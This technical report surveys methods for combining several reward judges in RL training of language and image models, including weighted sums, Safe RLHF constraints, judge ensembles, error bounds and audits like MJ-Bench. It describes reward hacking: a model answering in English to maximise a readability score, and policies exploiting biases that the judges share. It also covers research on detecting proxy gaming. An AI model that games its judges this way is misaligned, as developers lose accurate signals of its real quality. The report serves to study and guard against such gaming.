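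Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, using one judge to score accuracy and another to score readability. The two scores had equal weights, but one judge's scores dominated the combined reward. In a run with a model called Sarashina, the readability scores had the larger spread. Readability rose from 0.70 to 0.86, while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62. A Llama model trained in the same way produced at least one output in English instead of Japanese, which contained no difficult Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

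The spread also changes as the policy learns. Suppose a safety judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the policy fails 1% of the time. About 92% of groups of eight outputs then contain no failure, so the judge has no effect on them. Most of the other groups contain one failure, which raises the spread to 0.33. Safety therefore affects training in bursts that become rarer as the policy improves. GDPO divides each judge's scores by their own spread before adding them. This brings each judge's influence closer to its stated weight, but it can also magnify trivial differences between outputs that are all about equally safe.

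### Three pictures and a missing compromise

Even with weights that mean what they say, a weighted sum can overlook a reasonable compromise. Suppose the policy can produce three pictures of a nurse at work, with scores for fidelity and aesthetics:

- A scores (0.9, 0.2). It is accurate but ugly.
- B scores (0.2, 0.9). It is beautiful but barely matches the prompt.
- C scores (0.5, 0.5).

C is Pareto-optimal, since A is worse on aesthetics and B is worse on fidelity. Here is how four of the rules score the pictures:

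| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with weight w on fidelity and 1 − w on aesthetics | 0.2 + 0.7w | 0.9 − 0.7w | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Fidelity, with a veto if aesthetics is below 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A's weighted sum is at least 0.55 when w is at least 0.5, and B's is at least 0.55 when w is at most 0.5. No weighted sum selects C, but the other three rules do.

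On a graph of the two scores, C lies below the straight line from A to B. A weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge, which *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* calls the convex hull. The survey's example is a mine owner who prefers a site with two minerals to richer sites with only one. If the mixed site is poor enough, no pair of positive prices will make it the best choice. *ParetoHqD* (2025) applies the same objection to language models. When the best available combinations of scores curve inward, only the endpoints of the curve can have the highest weighted sum.

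But a policy can alternate between pictures like A and B. Its average scores are then (0.55, 0.55), which beat C on both dimensions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves more generally that if a policy chooses at random between two others, its average reward is the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of choosing each. Mixing the policies that weighted sums can find is therefore enough to match or beat every other policy on average scores, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) also explains. The case against weighted sums therefore applies to single outputs but not to averages.

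*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) nevertheless argues that the limitation is particularly serious in reinforcement learning, because the scores depend on a network's parameters in a non-convex way. Non-convexity may prevent a particular network from learning a good mixture, but it does not change which averages are possible in principle.

Whether the average is the right measure depends on the use. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes thousands of videos, and cares about average speed and power use, with a patient who will have a treatment only once. Someone who asks for one picture of a nurse is more like the patient, and gets a picture that is either ugly or inaccurate.

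The order of operations therefore matters for every rule except the weighted sum. For the policy that alternates between A and B, the minimum of the two average scores is 0.55, which beats C's 0.5. But the average of the minimums is 0.2, so C wins. GRPO scores each output before averaging, so a minimum reward would lead it towards C. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them tie, so a small error by either judge could stop the policy from alternating and tip it towards one of them.

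The rules that can reach C are also harder to train with. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) report that fixed Tchebycheff rules often make robot training noisy and unstable, and propose a smoothed version that becomes stricter when the objectives agree. In the small test environments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a Tchebycheff rule found several compromises that a weighted sum missed, but it did not find all of them. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar failures with nonlinear rules that are promising in theory. None of these tests used a panel of judges to train a chatbot or an image generator, so they show only what might go wrong there.

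### A smooth version of "and"

Suppose the developer wants outputs that are helpful and harmless, not outputs with a high total. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a reward from this aim. Like CGPO, their method uses a logistic function to turn the difference between two reward-model scores into a probability of preference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues chose a reference score for each prompt and dimension, and counted an answer as good on that dimension if people would prefer it to an answer with the reference score. With rᵢ for the reward model's score and σ now standing for the logistic function, the formulas are:

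probability that the answer is good on dimension i = σ(rᵢ − referenceᵢ)

reward = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ − referenceᵢ)

The reason for using logarithms is the penalty that keeps a policy close to the original model. Under a penalty of strength γ, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/γ). If γ is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good, the multiplier is that probability. Adding the logarithms for all the dimensions gives the logarithm of the product of their probabilities. That product is the probability that the answer is good on every dimension, provided the judgments are independent given the prompt and answer.

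For example, one answer might have a 90% chance of being good on each of two dimensions, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The raw reward-model scores add up to the same total for both, because the second answer's very high score offsets its poor one. The transformed reward depends on the product of the probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the other, so training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

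The independence assumption does not always matter. Here, however the judgments are related, the balanced answer has at least an 80% chance of being good on both dimensions, and the other answer has at most a 45% chance. But if an answer has a 60% chance on each dimension, its chance of being good on both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Separate reward models cannot narrow that range, because neither contains information about how the two judgments are related.

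The transformation also limits the reward for extreme scores. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% would make it about ten times as likely under the raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed ones. This is sensible because a learned judge probably can't reliably tell such answers apart. The transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw score when an answer is well below the reference, but hardly rises when the answer is well above it. The transformation acts as a soft "and" because a weak dimension substantially lowers the combined reward without ruling the answer out.

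The formula has no explicit weights, but the reference scores have a similar effect. A lower reference for helpfulness is easier to reach, which gives harmlessness more influence. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that a weighted sum worked best in reinforcement learning with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness. They then set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the original model's answers, somewhat higher than they otherwise would have.

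They compared the transformed reward with the best of nine weighted sums, counting an answer as a success if it beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed reward did better in reinforcement learning. It also did better without any training, when they drew up to 191 answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, which suggests that it ranked the answers better. They measured success with a larger reward model that they had not used in training. This is a fair test, but the larger model had learned from the same preference data and may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

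### Letting training set the price of harm

A developer who sees safety as a requirement can set a limit on harm and train the most helpful policy that stays within it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) does this with separate reward and cost models. Annotators marked whether each answer was harmful in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks, so its score rises with harm and crosses zero at the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

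The marks are needed because a constraint requires a zero point with a fixed meaning. Adding ten to every cost would leave all the rankings unchanged, so training a model only on rankings would not establish where safety begins.

During training, the policy tries to maximize the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, in effect the price of harm. The training program alternates between updating the policy and updating the price:

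ln λ (new) = ln λ (old) + α × λ (old) × (average cost − threshold)

Here α controls the size of the step. In the third round of training, Dai and colleagues set α to 0.04, started λ at 1 and required an average cost of at most −3. Suppose the average cost is −1. This is on the safe side of zero but 2 above the threshold, so ln λ rises by 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, and λ becomes 1.083. The program divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, so the cost's share of the weight rises from 50% to 52%. Once the average cost falls below −3, λ starts to fall and helpfulness's share grows.

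Updating ln λ keeps λ positive. But the step is proportional to the old λ, so a very small λ recovers slowly. If λ had fallen to 0.01, the same excess cost would raise ln λ by only 0.0008. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that handle both images and text.

Over three rounds, the share of answers that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier was not the only cause, because the team also collected new preference data in each round and, from the second round on, added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They compared the adjustable λ more directly with seven fixed values between 0.01 and 100. None of the fixed values combined helpfulness and harmlessness as well, according to GPT-4.

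In theory, a fixed weight could do as well as the multiplier λ. If the policy can take any form and training converges to the best solution, λ also converges, and using its final value as a fixed weight from the start would produce the same policy. The main benefit of the multiplier is that it searches for this value during training. None of the seven fixed weights was between 1 and 2, so a better one may lie in that range.

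### Whether the price settles

The policy and the safety penalty each adjust to the other a step late. The penalty rises while the policy is unsafe, the policy overcorrects, the penalty falls, and harm returns. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that standard methods generally guarantee only that the average over all training steps approaches the solution. Developers release the policy from the last step, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

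The "optimistic" method anticipates the next change by updating λ with twice the current signal minus the previous one. If the excess cost has fallen from 2 to 1.5, for example, the method treats it as 1 and raises λ less. In a toy problem with two possible answers, the optimistic method settled, while the standard one kept oscillating.

Li and colleagues proved that the last step of the optimistic method approaches the best policy and the right multipliers, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Their proof requires suitable step sizes and these conditions:

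- At least one policy satisfies every constraint with some room to spare.
- All rewards lie within fixed limits.
- The original model gives every possible output at least some minimum probability.
- The training program can set the probability of each output to each prompt directly and exactly.

No large network meets the last condition, because changing its parameters to affect one answer affects others too. For networks, Li and colleagues proved a weaker result, with further assumptions about how smoothly the probabilities respond to the parameters and how accurate each update is. The policy then converges to within some distance of the best solution the network can represent, but may never reach that solution. The distance depends partly on the minimum probability of an output, which is tiny for long answers, so the guarantee could be very loose.

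They also tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter language model, using the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. The optimistic version scored higher than the standard method on both helpfulness and safety. But they deliberately chose large step sizes that made the standard method unstable, so careful tuning of that method might have narrowed the gap.

### Safe on average

Dai and colleagues first required every answer to be safe. They replaced this constraint with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. The two constraints can lead to very different policies.

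Suppose the second score for pictures A, B and C is safety instead of aesthetics, and the developer wants the highest fidelity with a safety score of at least 0.4. If every picture has to meet the limit, C is the best choice, with a fidelity of 0.5. If only the average has to meet it, the policy can do better by producing A five times out of seven and B twice. Its average fidelity is then 0.7 and its average safety is 0.4, although five out of seven pictures score 0.2 for safety.

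*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". The problem also appears in Li and colleagues' toy example, where the best policy gives an answer that violates the constraint 30% of the time, and their method converges to that policy as intended.

Even the average limit may not hold after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model will satisfy the limit, and proposes a method that guarantees this with a chosen level of confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another approach, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. This can limit how often very harmful answers occur, which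 an average can hide. All these methods rely on a learned cost model, and a mathematical guarantee about its scores does not cover harm that the model fails to detect.

A hard veto gives zero reward to any output that fails the safety check, but training can still favour answers that sometimes fail, because it maximizes the average reward. Suppose bold answers score 0.9 but fail the check one time in ten, while cautious answers score 0.7 and always pass. Bold answers then earn 0.81 on average, so training favours them. A developer who cannot accept any failures also has to check outputs after training and block the ones that fail.

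### Who chooses the numbers

Sometimes the weights can be taken from existing data. For example, the mine owner in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* can weight the two minerals by their market prices. Fidelity and safety have no market prices, so someone has to decide how much each should count, and a more sophisticated formula usually just makes that decision harder to see.

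In *Safe RLHF*, the zero on the cost scale depends on the 14 categories in the annotation guidelines and on how about 70 crowdworkers applied them. The researchers moved the threshold from 0 to −3 after the first round. The mathematics works equally well with either number, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as how much harm each threshold lets through and how many harmless requests the resulting model refuses.

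Testing several weights and keeping the best still requires a definition of "best". The standard Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used is reasonable for a general chatbot, but a children's service might need a much stricter one for harmlessness. Li and colleagues treat the weights as a statement of the user's preferences, which is harder to apply when millions of people use the same model and disagree.

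The survey describes another option for when nobody can state the weights in advance. The developer trains several policies with different trade-offs, and a person compares the results and picks one. Training several policies takes more compute, but it is easier to choose between sets of nurse pictures than between weights of 0.6 and 0.7. The developer still has to decide who chooses, and whether the people who appear in the pictures or are affected by the model's mistakes have any say.

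## The mathematics of disagreement between judges

Every rule for combining scores passes on the judges' mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how far a developer can rely on disagreement between judges to reveal those mistakes in an ensemble, where all the judges score the same thing.

### What a score contains

For a given prompt, Afrin and Shihab write judge j's score for an output as:

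score = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

Here q is the output's true quality, which is the same for every judge. The offset bⱼ is the same for every output, so a judge that is harsh on hospital scenes, for example, lowers its scores for all the nurse pictures equally. The error eⱼ varies from picture to picture and averages zero over the pictures the policy would draw for that prompt. The scores must already be on a common scale.

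An offset can't change which picture wins, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. The harm comes from the errors, which have two parts:

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

All the judges share c, while uⱼ is specific to judge j. If c and the uⱼ are independent, the uⱼ have equal variances and the judges have equal offsets, then for J judges:

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

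Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. Averaging shrinks only the judge-specific error, and disagreement measures only the judge-specific error. (Unequal offsets would add to the disagreement without affecting which output wins.)

Suppose a picture of a nurse has a true fidelity of 0.5, and three judges all overrate it by 0.2 because she wears a white cap. Their individual errors are +0.1, 0 and −0.1, so they score it 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Averaging cancels the individual errors, but the result of 0.7 is still 0.2 too high. Without the shared error, the scores would be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which are just as far apart.

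An ensemble whose judges disagree less can have a less accurate average score. The table compares two ensembles of four judges in which every judge has an error variance of 0.20.

| | Mostly shared error | Mostly judge-specific error |
|---|---|---|
| Var(c) | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Var(u) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Error variance of the average | 0.1625 | 0.0575 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.0375 | 0.1425 |

The ensemble whose judges disagree almost four times as much has the more reliable average. In each column, the last two rows add up to 0.20, the error variance of one judge, and Afrin and Shihab show algebraically that this sum always equals that variance. So if each judge's accuracy stays the same, more disagreement means a better average. Disagreement is a warning only when it rises because the judges have become less accurate, for example on an odd picture that confuses each one differently.

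### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. In this model it is the shared part's fraction of the error variance. An ensemble of J judges then has the same error variance as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Four judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent judges. Doubling the ensemble to eight raises this only to 1.78, and no number of judges with that correlation can be worth more than two. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 helps far more, making the original four worth 3.1.

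The formula comes from survey sampling, where four people from one household give a pollster less information than four strangers do. Real ensembles are also worth far fewer independent judges than they contain. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language-model judges were worth 2.18, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten were worth 3.51. The unit is a typical member of the ensemble, so an ensemble worth 1.6 judges may still be less accurate than its best member.

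### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab's proof that judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error is short. Take any function h that assigns a number to each output and averages zero over the policy's outputs. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

The true quality and the shared error have both changed, but every score is the same, so anything computed from the scores, including the disagreement, is also the same.

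For example, suppose a policy draws two pictures equally often, one of a nurse in a white cap and one of a nurse in modern scrubs, and every judge gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.6. These scores may be right, or the true values may be 0.6 and 0.8, with a shared error of +0.2 on the cap and −0.2 on the scrubs. Training towards the cap would improve the pictures in the first case and make them worse in the second. Adding more judges with the same bias would not help to tell the cases apart.

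The developer therefore needs either an outside check or an assumption about what shared error looks like. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses an assumption. It looks for several hidden factors behind the judges' scores and treats the one that causes the strongest shared variation as quality, assuming that other factors, such as a preference for long answers, are weaker or affect only some of the judges. On 12 benchmarks, this method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores, without using correct labels.

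The assumption is plausible for a varied set of ordinary outputs. It is less safe during training, because a policy that has found a bias the judges share may produce outputs that differ more in how well they exploit it than in quality. The method could then measure the bias instead of quality. When the strongest factor may not be quality, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings, which brings back the outside check.

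### How selection magnifies error

Best-of-K selection favours outputs that the judges overrate. If all K pictures are equally good, the winner is simply the one with the luckiest error. Afrin and Shihab proved a limit on the winner's overstatement, meaning its average score minus its true quality:

expected overstatement ≤ average offset + √(2v log K)

The logarithm is natural, and v limits how widely the error of the average score can vary. If that error is normally distributed, v can be its variance. With v = 0.1, the square root is about 0.53 for K = 4 and 0.83 for K = 32. If the judges' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the winner of 32 could on average look up to 0.83 standard deviations better than it is, before any offset.

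The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors. For any positive number λ, the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Setting λ to √(2 log K / v) minimizes this bound and gives the square root in the formula.

The value of v depends on the effective number of judges. In the table, each judge's errors are normal with a variance of 0.16, and the last two columns give √(2v log K).

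| Ensemble | v | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.16 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Four judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Four independent judges | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

At K = 32, adding any number of similar judges to the four correlated ones would lower the limit only from 0.83 to 0.74. Making the four judges independent would lower it to 0.53.

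These figures are upper limits, and actual overstatement may be much smaller. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit. An overstated winner may still be good, since selection also favours outputs that really are better. The expected loss of quality compared with the best of the K outputs is at most 2√(2v log K), and in the simulations the loss stayed below 12% of that limit.

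### Why training can break the limit

The theorem allows the K outputs to depend on one another, but it has other conditions:

- The judges' scores are on a common scale.
- The outputs come from a fixed distribution, and the errors average zero over it.
- Large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with variance v.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when very large errors are too common, a policy can raise its average score without limit while staying almost identical to the original model and doing no better in reality. It does this by producing hugely overrated outputs slightly more often. If one output in a thousand is overrated by 10,000 points, the average rises by 10. The two language reward models examined in the paper did not appear to have such errors, and this extreme case cannot occur when scores have fixed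 upper and lower limits.

Training also moves the policy much further than choosing among a few outputs does. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a similar limit for the change in reward under any policy, including a trained one. It replaces log K with the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The same inequality applies to the error of the average score:

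rise in average error ≤ √(2v × KL divergence)

Keeping the best of 32 independent outputs gives a KL divergence of at most 2.5. A training run that reached a KL divergence of 20 would have moved the policy as far as keeping the best of about 1.3 billion outputs. At that divergence, with v = 0.1, the limit would be 2.0.

Even that limit holds only if v is right, and the measured variance can be far too small to use as v. Suppose the judges' only error is to overrate white caps by 0.5, and the original policy draws a cap in 1% of its pictures. The variance of the error is then about 0.0025. Training raises the share of caps to 90% and changes nothing else, so the average error rises from 0.005 to 0.45. The KL divergence is about 3.8, and using the measured variance as v gives a limit of only 0.14. The theorem still holds, because its condition on large errors requires v to be at least about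 0.027 here. But a developer who looked at a few dozen early pictures might not have seen any caps.

Afrin and Shihab extend their theorem to searches that react to earlier scores, provided the errors still average zero and stay within the same limits given everything the search has seen. They warn that repeated training can break this condition by moving the policy towards outputs on which the judges are no longer calibrated. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes the same problem in its definition of reward hacking, which occurs when a judge's score correlates with the true reward on the original policy's outputs, but a policy trained on that score earns a lower true reward than the original.

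### From an ensemble to a specialist panel

Afrin and Shihab's theorems cover judges that score the same thing. The extension below to specialist panels is this report's own reasoning.

A safety judge and an aesthetics judge aim at different true values. Leaving offsets aside, the gap between their scores is:

safety score − aesthetics score = (true safety − true aesthetics) + (safety error − aesthetics error)

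Judges in an ensemble all score the same quantity, so the true values cancel when one score is subtracted from another, and any difference left is error. In a specialist panel, each judge scores a different dimension and the true values usually differ, so the spread of scores reflects both real trade-offs and mistakes.

A picture that scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for aesthetics may be a dull picture of a nurse at a desk, in which case both judges are right. It could also be a striking picture with a true aesthetics value of 0.8, which the aesthetics judge has underrated by 0.6. *Position* (2025) found this kind of mistake in HPSv3, the preference model that JoyAI-Image used to score naturalness. HPSv3 marks down photographs with deliberate blur or grain even when the prompt asks for those effects.

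Comparing scores cannot reveal an error shared by every judge in an ensemble, and for the same reason it cannot reveal any error in a panel with one judge per dimension. If the true aesthetics value changes, an opposite change in the aesthetics judge's error can cancel it, leaving every judge's score the same. Even if the safety, fidelity and fairness judges are all excellent, their scores would be the same whether the aesthetics judge was right or wrong.

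The best-of-K limit also applies to a weighted sum if "true quality" means the weighted sum of the true values. But it gives little information about any one dimension. With four equal weights, overstating safety by 0.4 adds only 0.1 to the total.

Averaging judges of different dimensions also helps less than averaging judges of the same dimension. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 on every dimension, each judge's error has a variance of 0.16, and true qualities and errors are all independent. Averaging four judges of one dimension leaves the variance of true quality at 1 and reduces the error variance to 0.04, so the ratio of true variance to error variance is 25 to 1. Averaging four judges of different dimensions reduces the error variance to 0.04 but also reduces the true variance to 0.25, so the ratio is 6.25 to 1, the same as for a single judge. This ratio matters more than the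 size of the error because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the combined score.

Published methods don't always distinguish trade-offs from errors. In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) calculate a separate advantage for each dimension and drop outputs whose advantages conflict. They also shrink the update for prompts with many such outputs, because they regard the training signal from those prompts as noisy. Their models used software tools and balanced helpfulness with safety better than models trained with earlier methods, so the filter may be useful. But it doesn't distinguish the dull, safe picture, which reflects a trade-off, from the underrated one, which reflects a judge's error.

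The filter can also remove the examples that show the trade-off. Of the earlier pictures A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.2, 0.9) and C (0.5, 0.5), the strictest version of the filter keeps only C, which has a slightly negative advantage on both dimensions because the group means are 0.53.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that when a policy exploits one image judge, the other judges can detect this and give lower scores. But they interpreted the same pattern as evidence of a real conflict when they trained an image generator only on CLIP, a score of how well a picture matches its prompt. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.27%, while two human-preference scores had fallen by 2.78% and 4.38%.

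Exploitation could also explain those results, since CLIP was the worst of the four judges at predicting people's choices. Another score related to fidelity rose by 6.16%, which supports the trade-off explanation unless that judge shares CLIP's errors.

Judges can disagree before the policy has had any chance to exploit them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) tested reward models for summary quality and faithfulness on summaries from a model that had not been optimized for either. The two reward models put only 43.6% of pairs of summaries in the same order. A developer who first saw that figure late in training might wrongly blame reward hacking.

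### Telling a mistake from a trade-off

One remedy is to use a small ensemble of judges for each dimension. If one aesthetics judge gives the picture 0.2 and a second gives it 0.8, the developer knows which dimension to check. If both give it 0.2, the picture is probably dull, although the judges may share a bias.

Adding a second judge for each dimension improves accuracy only modestly, since two judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.33 independent judges. The main benefit is that disagreement between the two reveals some of their errors. Running the same judge twice reveals only the random part of its error, because a consistent mistake will appear both times. For a similar reason, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concludes that adding test items to a benchmark does not remove a judge's bias towards a particular system, whereas adding judges reduces its effect.

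The second judge also needs to make different mistakes from the first, which is hard to arrange. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge made mistakes in the same places. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) showed that policies can exploit an ensemble whose members make similar errors.

An option that uses fewer resources is to learn how the dimensions usually vary together and flag unusual combinations. Suppose safety scores average 0.7 and aesthetics scores 0.6, both have a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation is 0.6. A picture with a safety score of 0.9 would then have an expected aesthetics score of 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.16. An aesthetics score of 0.2 would be more than three of these smaller standard deviations below the expected score, so the system would flag the picture.

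An unusual combination of scores may be correct, and real conflicts between dimensions are common. In the data used in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), helpfulness and honesty had a correlation of 0.715 but conflicted in 24.2% of samples.

The correlation between dimensions may also weaken because training is succeeding. Ba and colleagues explain that a poor policy can often improve on every dimension at once, but a policy close to Pareto-optimal usually cannot.

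*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a monitor that learns the expected correlation between the judge's score and the true reward early in training, then raises an alarm if the correlation drops by more than 0.5. This requires an outside measurement of the true reward. If the monitor instead tracked the correlation between the scores on two dimensions of a panel, it could not distinguish exploitation from a trade-off.

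An outside check on a sample of outputs can expose an error that every judge of a dimension shares. People could rate the pictures, or a program could count the nurses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes calibrating a judge on a small set of trusted labels. Because the calibration may no longer hold once the policy has changed, it also proposes using a fresh sample from each new policy to test whether the judge's remaining errors still average zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses a limited number of human labels to correct a judge's average scores, but leaves such shifts to future work.

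A random sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of missing a flaw that affects 1% of all outputs. If training spreads the flaw to 10%, a new sample of 100 will almost certainly include it. Repeated small checks are therefore good at catching a flaw as the policy learns to exploit it, and checking more of the highest-scoring outputs should catch it sooner.

Outside checks have errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in a single check look exactly like errors that the judges share. In a simulation where the average score had an error variance of 0.625, using one noisy check gave an estimate of 1.626, while using two checks with independent errors gave 0.623. An exact test and a separate judge might have nearly independent errors, but two closely related language models probably would not.

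A formal guarantee requires much more data than spotting a common flaw does. In Afrin and Shihab's audit of real judges, 80 pairs of checked answers gave no useful limit on error, and they estimate that a precise limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

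## Audits of whether each judge measures only its own dimension

Before training starts, a developer can test a judge on fixed examples with known answers. When each dimension has its own judge, each judge must score its dimension accurately, and its score must not depend on the other dimensions. For instance, an aesthetics judge that prefers pictures with more bare skin works against the safety judge. Most published audits measure only accuracy.

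### MJ-Bench

Chen and colleagues built MJ-Bench in 2024, so the judges they tested are now old. But it covers the four dimensions of the nurse example and puts the same judges through all of them. The team made the examples differently for each dimension:

- **Fidelity:** A vision-language model picked pairs of pictures from three public datasets, and people checked that one picture matched the prompt better.
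- **Safety:** For violent or shocking content, a language model removed the one or two most toxic words from a prompt, and an image generator drew both versions. For sexual content, an editing model covered the explicit part of an existing image with an object that suited the scene.
- **Quality:** An editing model distorted part of a person, such as a hand or face, or the team blurred the picture.
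- **Fairness:** The team edited pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study to vary their apparent age, race, gender and other traits. A pair counted as correct if the judge rated both people about equally likely to do the job.

The table shows selected results as percentages of correct pairs. The first three columns leave out ties, and guessing would score about 50% in them.

| Judge | Fidelity | Safety | Quality | Fairness |
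|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.5 | 33.3 | 68.4 | 57.4 |
| PickScore | 64.6 | 42.2 | 89.6 | 31.0 |
| HPS | 70.1 | 41.3 | 93.5 | 55.0 |
| ImageReward | 64.7 | 38.7 | 81.8 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b (open model) | 51.9 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 67.0 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 65.8 |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0 | 95.1 | 96.7 | 55.6 |

The first four judges are small scoring models, and all of them chose the unsafe picture more often than the safe one. How the team made the pairs may partly explain this. If a judge was given the original toxic prompt, the unsafe picture was also the more faithful one. The judge could then have been right about fidelity, but in a panel its score would still have counted against the safe picture.

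GPT-4o rated about 65% of the safety pairs as ties, which would give GRPO nothing to learn from, though it was right about every pair it decided. PickScore tied much less often and was usually wrong. In a panel containing both, PickScore would often have favored the unsafe picture with no opposing signal from GPT-4o.

Some open models' choices also depended heavily on the order of the pictures. InternVL chose the more faithful picture 75.8% of the time when it came first and 34.8% when it came second.

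Chen and colleagues then trained copies of an image generator on feedback from six of the judges and asked people to rank the results. The copy trained on HPS came first on fidelity and last on safety, as expected from the audit. The audit was a poor predictor of the fairness ranking. GPT-4 Vision had the highest fairness score of the six judges, but the copy trained on its feedback came fourth.

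### Where image judges stand now

Newer judges still often choose wrongly between generated pictures. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that on MMRB2, a recent benchmark for image judges, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 70.8% of the time when it saw both pictures. Two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, were correct 64.1% and 59.4% of the time. When Gemini scored each picture separately, as many GRPO systems require, its accuracy was at most 62.1%.

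*Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trained a judge for fidelity, visual quality and safety, but not fairness. The judge scored 66.1% on MJ-Bench's fidelity pairs with ties counted as errors, the same as GPT-4 Vision a year earlier. Judges of text about images have had similar trouble. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, found that the best models of the time reached 72% and that most were weak on reasoning and safety.

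People also disagree about pictures, which limits how well any judge can do. *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared each human rater with the average of the other raters and did the same for a vision-language model. The average correlation was 0.68 for the people and 0.72 for the model, which did best on whether a picture matched its prompt. So on that dimension, a good current judge may be about as useful as another person.

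A good result on one benchmark often doesn't carry over to another. In Xu, Huang and colleagues' *VisionReward* (2026), HPS matched human preferences on 83.3% of pairs from the dataset used for its training, but on only 55.6% of pairs from a new test set. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language-model judges and found that some changed rank by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. Two judges gave almost the same verdicts when run twice, but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) notes that consistent scores can still fail to measure what they should.

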